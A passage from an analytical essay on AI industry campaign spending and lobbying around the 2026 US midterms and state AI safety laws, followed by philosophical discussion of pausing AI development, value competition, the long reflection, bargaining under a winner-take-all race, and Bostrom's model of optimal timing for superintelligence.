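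Stan puts the spending for Graham by two of the network's super PACs at $4.8 million. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) gives $4.5 million from the third-quarter filings, more than three times what any other candidate had received from pro-AI groups. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives nearly $4.1 million across the primary runoff and the general election. By any of these figures, the industry spent a lot to support Graham while her opponent was using the industry against her.

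Public First called the elections a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. The group had some successes, including in Colorado's 8th District, where it spent $600,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans, who lost to Manny Rutinel. But it had also spent $960,000 in an Alabama primary on Rhett Marques, a Republican who lost in November. The Republican senators Jon Husted and Roger Marshall both lost after Tomorrow Together, another group in favour of regulation, announced $2.5 million in advertisements against them (Gold, 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*).

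A strong year for Democrats explains much of this. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress. Most Republicans lost, regardless of which side of the AI industry had supported them. Tomorrow Together chose two Republicans to oppose, so its record would look good even if its advertisements had no effect.

AI super PACs, including groups outside the two main networks, spent a total of $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. Stan reported that Leading the Future spent about $10 million of this on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left. Money also went to state races, and WYSU (2026) reported that Leading the Future had funded a group supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, where AI regulation was in dispute.

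### Why win rates mislead

A spokesman for the super PAC Fairshake said it had supported the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Fairshake spent $154.5 million, about half of it on losing campaigns.

A donor with no influence could have done almost as well as Fairshake. If it had backed the same 74 favourites, who all won, and chosen sides in the 18 competitive races by tossing a coin, it would have expected to win 83 of the 92 races (74 + 9), or 90%. Fairshake won 84 on White's count, or 91%.

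White's tracker in *Election results* covered crypto and AI spending on the primaries for 88 seats. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91%, but only 72% of the dollars they spent backed the winning side. They spent small sums on many easy races and large sums on a few hard ones.

A low win rate can also be misleading, because the threat of campaign spending may sway legislators who never face it. If a legislator drops a bill after seeing what happened to Bores, Leading the Future has benefited in a way that doesn't appear in election results. White thinks much of Fairshake's power in Congress comes from this kind of fear, and that the 2026 results have weakened it. In 2024 Fairshake claimed credit for the defeat of Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. The crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him from returning in 2026, and he won. Public First's apparent wealth may have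 countered the fear of Leading the Future by convincing some politicians that they could support regulation without facing it alone.

### Lobbying costs less

The developers and chip makers spent much less on lobbying the federal government, though their disclosures don't show how much of it concerned AI. In 2025 Meta reported about $26 million, Google and Amazon well over $10 million each, Nvidia about $5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. Nvidia and Anthropic had each spent less than $1 million in 2024.

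Leading the Future spent $8.1 million campaigning against Bores, more than twice what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in all of 2025. The campaign decided, at most, who would hold one House seat, whereas lobbyists can work on every bill.

Nvidia got two decisions it wanted in December 2025. It had opposed a proposal to make chip makers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, and Congress left that proposal out of the annual defence bill. Trump also said he would let the company sell its H200 chips to China. Jensen Huang had argued for such sales in person, but the government was to receive a quarter of the revenue, which gave Trump a separate reason to agree.

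### The attempts to override state laws

Federal preemption of state AI laws faced strong opposition before Leading the Future existed. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Republican governors objected, as did state attorneys general from both parties. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

Senators were less opposed to the idea than that vote suggests. Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, had been negotiating a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican, until the day before. When their deal collapsed, even Cruz voted to remove the provision.

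Leading the Future launched the following month. House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the defence bill that autumn and gave up in early December. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order instead. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In it, Trump also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. The order could discourage states from passing new laws but couldn't repeal existing ones.

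In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national AI law that would override many state laws. By July, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) had described a single national framework as the industry's consistent goal. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reported in August that Trump had pushed to preempt "cumbersome" state laws. Congress had not passed such a law by early December. By then OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety rules, and Amodei had proposed a federal law that would mostly let states go further.

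Two attempts in Congress to preempt state AI laws failed, one before the super PACs existed and one after. Preemption requires a new law, so congressional inaction hurt the industry on this issue. Inaction also meant that no federal safety rules passed, which helped the many donors who opposed them, but Congress might have been just as inactive without the spending.

### What changed in California and New York

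State legislatures did pass safety laws, and there it is possible to compare drafts.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI bill in 2024 after much of the industry campaigned against it. Its less strict successor, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and protects employees who raise concerns. An earlier draft also required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement shortly before the final vote. Technology companies had fought similar requirements elsewhere. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, and Newsom signed it on September 29.

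New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Technology companies then lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, who at first proposed replacing most of the bill with language from California's law. She signed it in December after the sponsors agreed to major changes, which the legislature adopted in 2026.

| Provision of the RAISE Act | As the legislature passed it | After the agreed changes |
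|---|---|---|
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Developers covered | Those that spent over $100 million on computing power for training | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Reporting of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |

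The loss of the ban matters most for a slowdown, because no other provision could have required a developer to hold back a finished model. The fines also became small for companies of this size. A $3 million fine would be less than 0.02% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

Industry pressure is the most likely reason for these changes, since they moved the text towards a law that the companies had already accepted. Hochul was also under pressure from Trump's executive order, issued about a week before she signed the act, which may have made a law that matched California's look easier to defend. The sponsors also kept some provisions that the companies hadn't asked for. New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and it is setting up an office to oversee developers.

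In September 2026, Newsom signed two California laws on independent evaluation, reviving the idea of outside audits from the bill he vetoed in 2024. OpenAI had opposed that bill but backed the two new laws, so at least one large developer had moved towards regulation while Leading the Future was campaigning against it.

### Was the money working?

Stan reported that in October 2026 Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. He had reasons to distance OpenAI from Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president was funding while the company asked for national safety rules. But the election results a few weeks later supported his claim. The network's most expensive victory had sent another supporter of AI safety towards Congress, and its biggest general election bet had lost.

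Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on election day. This is strong evidence that the industry has failed to make itself popular. It is weaker evidence about what voters think of safety rules, because people can vote against a data centre over noise, water or electricity prices without having a view on how developers should test their models. A legislator could please these voters by blocking data centres without regulating AI models.

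The evidence for quieter influence comes mainly from areas that few voters were following. Campaign Legal Center, which supports stricter limits on political money, argues that the industry's donations to Trump's inauguration and his causes brought it clear "returns" in policy. The executive order and the voluntary White House accord are consistent with that argument. But Trump already wanted AI to advance quickly, which could also explain both policies, and he let his Commerce Department force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. Timing alone isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

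The New York amendments are better evidence, because both versions of the text are public and the companies had said what they wanted. Lobbyists won those changes, including the removal of the ban on releasing dangerous models, between June and December 2025. Leading the Future had not yet spent anything on the race against Bores, the law's author, whom its advertisements later helped to defeat.

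## Whose values gain and whose lose when competition is held back?

People who share a view of the future can lose influence without changing their minds if groups with other views build up wealth, armies or AI systems faster. Holding competition back slows this shift, so people whose values hinder them in competition gain at the expense of people whose values help them compete.

### How competition selects values

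Suppose two communities each own half the world's wealth. One reinvests all it can and hands decisions to AI as early as possible, so its wealth grows by 3% a year. The other takes more time off and checks its AI systems more carefully, so its wealth grows by 2% a year. After 100 years the faster community owns 73% of the wealth, and after 200 years it owns 88%. A pause that stopped both from growing would leave them with half each.

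The faster community's values spread because they favour growth, expansion and early delegation, not because the community won an argument. Its own members might reject those values if they took the time to think about them.

Christiano imagines a person who wants something to spread from Earth and doesn't care what it is. A pause would hurt that person, while an open race would hurt someone who wants to leave most of space untouched.

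Christiano hoped that patient people could keep up by delegating the competition to AI, but some writers on AI alignment doubt this. The AI would have to keep its owners' values while it redesigned itself many times, and checking each new version takes time. A rival that wants powerful successors and doesn't much care what they value can skip the checks. Countries that founded colonies took a similar gamble. Many colonies broke away, but some became so influential that they spread much of the founding country's culture anyway.

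If these writers are right, careful groups would keep losing influence even with well-aligned AI. Their evidence is that the most powerful societies today are not the ones that try hardest to keep their members' values fixed. But an AI might be able to copy its own values exactly, which no society can do with a person's values.

### When rules turn people into rivals

Competition may also wrong the people who take part in it, whoever wins. In *Pitting People Against Each Other*, the philosopher Waheed Hussain (2020) argues that institutions can mistreat people by making each person's access to something important depend on another person's failure.

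Hussain's main example is a physics department with two junior professors. At first, each will get a permanent job if they make a significant contribution to the field, and each has a 50% chance. The department then changes the rules so that only the one with the more important contribution gets a job. The contest is fair, and each still has a 50% chance, but every paper one publishes now damages the other's prospects, and each has a strong reason to ignore the damage. He thinks the department has mistreated them even if they remain close friends.

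He doesn't accept scarcity as an excuse for making people rivals. If two patients need the only available kidney, one of them must go without, but a hospital can avoid making them rivals by drawing lots instead of having them play tennis for it.

Hussain accepts plenty of competition but objects when people compete for something everybody needs, can't easily leave, and belong to a group whose members ought to care about one another, such as colleagues or fellow citizens. He doesn't discuss AI, and an AI race fits these conditions imperfectly. A company can leave the market, but its country's citizens can't easily escape the results. His theory demands less between countries, because he thinks people in different countries owe one another concern mainly for survival and bodily safety. A race that endangered everyone's survival might still violate that duty.

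He suggests either taking important goods out of the competition or lowering the stakes. A university system can do the first by admitting every student who reaches a set score, instead of only the top thousand. A safety rule that lets every developer release a model once it meets a fixed standard works the same way, though developers would still compete for customers. To lower the stakes, a government can guarantee basic health care to people who lose out in the job market. Sharing the winnings of an AI race would have a similar effect, and in the race model it also makes developers more careful.

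Such rules suit people who value solidarity better than they suit people who care mostly about total output. Hussain accepts that a society may have to give up some output, but he notes that competition also wastes money, for example on advertising that gives buyers no information.

### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed delaying the most consequential choices for far longer than any AI pause. During this "long reflection", humanity would work out what is ultimately valuable before doing anything irreversible. *Quotes about the long reflection* gives the example of deciding whether to spread to the stars. In Ord's version, people would first greatly reduce the risk of extinction and similar disasters, then reflect, and only then act on their conclusions. He suggested that the reflection last centuries or more, and MacAskill has suggested perhaps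 a million years.

Even such a long wait may lose little of the value at stake. In a comment on his essay, Christiano guessed that each year's delay in settling space would lose about a billionth of that value. At that rate, a million years would lose 0.1%. If the reflection improved the result by 1%, the gain would be ten times the loss. This calculation gives almost no weight to the people who would live and die during the wait.

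People could also put off the reflection until they have superintelligent AI to help, but waiting helps only if nobody makes an irreversible choice first and whoever controls the superintelligence wants other people's reflection to count. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a similar objection, that nobody needs to prepare now for problems other than alignment because an aligned superintelligence could solve them.

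The economist Robin Hanson thinks a "long reflection" would be dangerous. He attacked the idea in a blog post, *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021), and *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion, reprints his main argument. He argues that many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require coordination strong enough to count as world government. People would get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto the end, and the reflection might last forever.

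Some participants in the discussion replied that a long reflection could allow changes that are hard to reverse and forbid only irreversible ones. Another answered that almost anything short of extinction can be reversed with enough sacrifice, so it isn't clear what such a rule would forbid. Others pointed out that people lived with very little change for most of history, and that the alternative to reflection might be an AI disaster.

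Hanson's objection is much stronger against a wait of centuries than against most AI slowdowns. He accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, and Amodei's plan fits that description quite well. The objection applies more strongly to proposals without an end date. For example, people who wanted the ban in the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* to be permanent would only have to prevent the scientific agreement needed to lift it.

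A long reflection would favour people who are content with the world roughly as it is, and anyone with a veto. It would disadvantage people who want new kinds of life soon. One participant preferred even an unrestrained economy of copied human minds, the subject of Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, to a reflection that never ended.

### Competition as a check on bad thinking

Christiano shares some of Hanson's unease. He wrote that competition is an important "sanity-check" on deliberation and that getting rid of it is "scary", though on balance he would still separate the two. If the separation were perfect, how well people thought would have no effect on how much they controlled. He imagines three people who would normally lose influence to their rivals:

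- Alice doesn't care what happens to her resources and never wants to think about it.
- Bob belongs to a community that reasons badly. It keeps getting facts wrong and reaches insane conclusions about what to do.
- Charlie is careless. Given enough time, he will build a misaligned AI or drive himself mad.

Competition doesn't deal equally well with Alice, Bob and Charlie. Alice loses influence, but it goes to people who want it and may not use it any better. Bob suffers for mistakes that make him lose, such as misjudging how a weapon works, but a false belief that helps his community fight will survive. Competition is least reliable as a check on Charlie's carelessness where that carelessness does the most harm. It would probably ruin him in most businesses, but in an AI race, skipping precautions can put him in front, and a disaster would harm other people too.

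Christiano would like to keep some of competition's discipline without its danger. Countries could compete to be good places to live instead of fighting wars. Societies could also restrict how people use their resources until those people reach some standard of competence, which would give a lot of power to whoever set the standard. Careful people could test themselves by looking for choices that would make them lose to a rival and asking whether they still stood by those choices.

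### Do communities stay stuck in error?

Wei Dai suspected that most people can't deliberate well without competition. In his view, today's habits of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because societies that had them conquered others, or because other societies copied them to avoid conquest or to live better. People also hold beliefs partly to impress others, so without outside pressure, their standards of reasoning may drift like clothing fashions.

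Christiano replied that he saw little evidence of communities getting permanently stuck. He said many cases of decline involved violence or insecure property, whereas he was imagining a separation in which everyone was safe and prosperous. Dai conceded that nobody can observe a permanent decline in advance, but he thought things were already getting worse. People close to him had become sure that the 2020 US presidential election was stolen, and he couldn't talk them out of it.

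Dai guessed that bad deliberation would destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that we would lose 10% to errors that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% to harder errors. He thought competition might halve the first loss but do little about the second, so it would save roughly 5% of the value. These guesses explain much of the disagreement. If competition saves only 5%, a fairly small distortion of people's values would be enough for it to do more harm than good.

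Christiano worried most about people locking in a mistaken view, for instance by telling their AI systems to uphold it forever. He was inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment, which would frustrate people already certain they are right.

### Manipulation during the talks

Even if AI systems do all of Alice and Bob's competing for them, the two would start competing again while they deliberate. The risk of manipulation gives each a reason to become smarter than the other as fast as possible, perhaps by relying on AI that they don't yet trust.

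Groups could think separately, possibly for a very long time, but they would lose the chance to correct each other, and one might come back hostile. They could instead agree early about what counts as manipulation and ban it. Dai thought a sane civilisation would already have many people working out how to make and enforce such agreements, and he complained that almost nobody was. Another commenter feared that small groups whose members trust one another might keep thinking well but be unable to convince outsiders of what they had learned.

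Keeping groups apart favours those whose beliefs wouldn't survive criticism, while open debate favours skilled persuaders, including whoever has the most persuasive AI. A citizens' assembly with agreed witnesses and rules of discussion is meant to avoid both problems, but on a much smaller scale.

### Bargaining before anyone has won

Slow deliberation has another drawback if the race continues at full speed. Alice and Bob might agree to treat each other well while neither knows who will win. But if one of them wins before they finish talking, the winner no longer needs an agreement.

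Suppose two groups are competing for all the world's resources, and the winner takes everything. Each group values a share at its square root, so the first tenth matters much more to it than the last. With even odds of getting everything, worth 1, or nothing, worth 0, competing is worth 0.5 to each group. An equal split is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, so both prefer to split.

Now suppose one group has a 90% chance of winning. The race is worth 0.9 to it, so it will accept a share x only if √x is at least 0.9, which means x is at least 81%. The race is worth 0.1 to the other group, so it will accept any share of at least 1%. In general, a group with probability p of winning accepts no less than p². The two groups' minimum shares add up to p² + (1 − p)², which leaves 2p(1 − p) to bargain over.

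| Stronger group's chance of winning | Its minimum share | Weaker group's minimum share | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Once everyone knows who has won, the loser has nothing left to bargain with, though the winner may still be generous.

If the groups divide the amount in the last column equally, each gets a share equal to its chance of winning. When the odds are 90 to 10, the stronger group gets 90%, which is worth 0.95 to it instead of 0.9, and the weaker group gets 10%, which is worth 0.32 to it instead of 0.1. The weaker group gains more, so it has more reason to want a pause that keeps the result uncertain while the groups talk.

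Some groups, perhaps including those who want to fill as much of the universe as possible with something, value every extra unit of resources equally. Such a group values half of all resources exactly as much as an even chance of getting everything, so it gains nothing by trading that chance for an equal split. If its probability of winning is p, it won't accept a share smaller than p. The minimum shares of two such groups always add up to 100%, because their chances of winning do, so no bargain can make both better off.

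An expansionist group can still gain from bargaining with a rival that has more modest wants. If each had an even chance of winning everything, a rival that values resources by their square root would accept as little as 25%, so the expansionist group could get nearly 75%. People who would be happy with a small part of the universe have a weak bargaining position because they have so much to fear from getting nothing.

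Even expansionist groups have a reason to settle, because the race is dangerous. If it has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe for everyone, two evenly matched groups each have a 40% chance of winning. If winning is worth 1, racing is worth 0.4 to each group and an equal split is worth 0.5, so both do better by settling.

An early bargain is useful only if it binds the winner, who will be tempted to break it. This conflicts with Christiano's wish to limit binding commitments, since a hurried bargain can lock in a mistake. He suggested a minimal agreement in which both sides avoid learning the result until they have worked out a better agreement. Alternatively, they could divide the resources long afterwards, based on a careful prediction of what they would have agreed. He called these ideas "pretty weird", and they would be very hard to apply to companies whose sales and models are public.

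### What delay costs people now alive

Many people would die during a long wait for superintelligence. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher best known for warning about its dangers, said in his 2014 book on the subject that the interests of people now alive favour speed (see the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 27*). In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out how much speed those interests favour. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient.

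About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom assumes that a safe superintelligence would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the probability x of it killing everyone was below about 97%, because 1,400(1 − x) would then be more than 40.

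The choice is less stark if researchers can make AI safer by waiting. In Bostrom's basic timing model, people die at a yearly rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it, while the risk of catastrophe falls at a rate r. From his formula for the best launch date, it follows that people should wait until the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

A higher death rate before the launch raises this figure, so people with less time left should accept more risk. The table applies the formula to people with different life expectancies, assuming that the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year.

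| Years left without superintelligence | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 months | 48% |
| 40 | 9 years | 19% |
| 60 | 13 years | 13% |

Bostrom adds that poor and miserable people have less to lose and more to gain, so giving priority to the worst off would shorten the wait. This assumes that they would receive the treatments, which several readers doubted.

The model probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that people have an average of 40 years left and a constant death rate, so 2.5% of them die each year. In reality, 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 1% of the world's population. The death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, but it starts much lower than the model assumes. Even someone who cared only about people now alive should therefore wait somewhat longer than the middle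 row suggests.

Bostrom's more detailed models often favour a pause of months or a few years once developers have a system that is nearly ready. Researchers could then make faster progress on safety by studying the real system. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His argument therefore counts against pausing early or for decades, but supports a leading developer that uses part of its lead to take precautions when its system is nearly ready.

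He also explains how a pause might never end. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they will always have reason to wait a few more decades. By then, other young and healthy people will have replaced them.

### Future people and people who want slower change

Bostrom left the interests of future generations for later work. The mathematician Häggström objected strongly to this. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that most people care about more than how long and how well they themselves will live. He thinks anyone who wants to build superintelligence should first have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In the replies to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom said he wouldn't defend a concern for existing people alone as the correct view, but thought it might deserve a voice in a "moral parliament" of several views.

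Even modest concern for future people makes a large difference. One reader suggested assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. In the table's 40-year case, that assumption extends the wait from 9 years to almost 20 and cuts the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

People disagree about how much the public cares about the distant future. One participant cited falling birth rates and slow action on climate change as signs that it cares little. Another replied that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years, and that most politicians would consider human extinction terrible even if everyone now alive died happily.

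Future people wouldn't always benefit from delay either. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that superintelligence could reduce other dangers, such as engineered diseases. Delay tends to make humanity's survival more likely if AI is more dangerous than all other threats combined, and less likely if it isn't. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole, while selfish people who valued their own survival should accept more risk. A developer whose leaders hoped to live for centuries might therefore launch before it was in humanity's interest.

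Other readers objected to judging the question by years of life at all. Some people want to live in a world they understand, and many religious or conservative people find biological immortality repellent. The chance of a longer life might not compensate them for living in a world they didn't recognise. They also couldn't easily avoid the change, because they can't live in a slower world while everyone else speeds up.

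Better medicine could reduce this conflict. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that doesn't require superintelligence, is expected within five years, and slows age-related decline by 90%. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then expose people to less risk of death than waiting 10 years does today. Old people could expect to live to see the launch, and everyone else would have more time to decide whether they wanted it.
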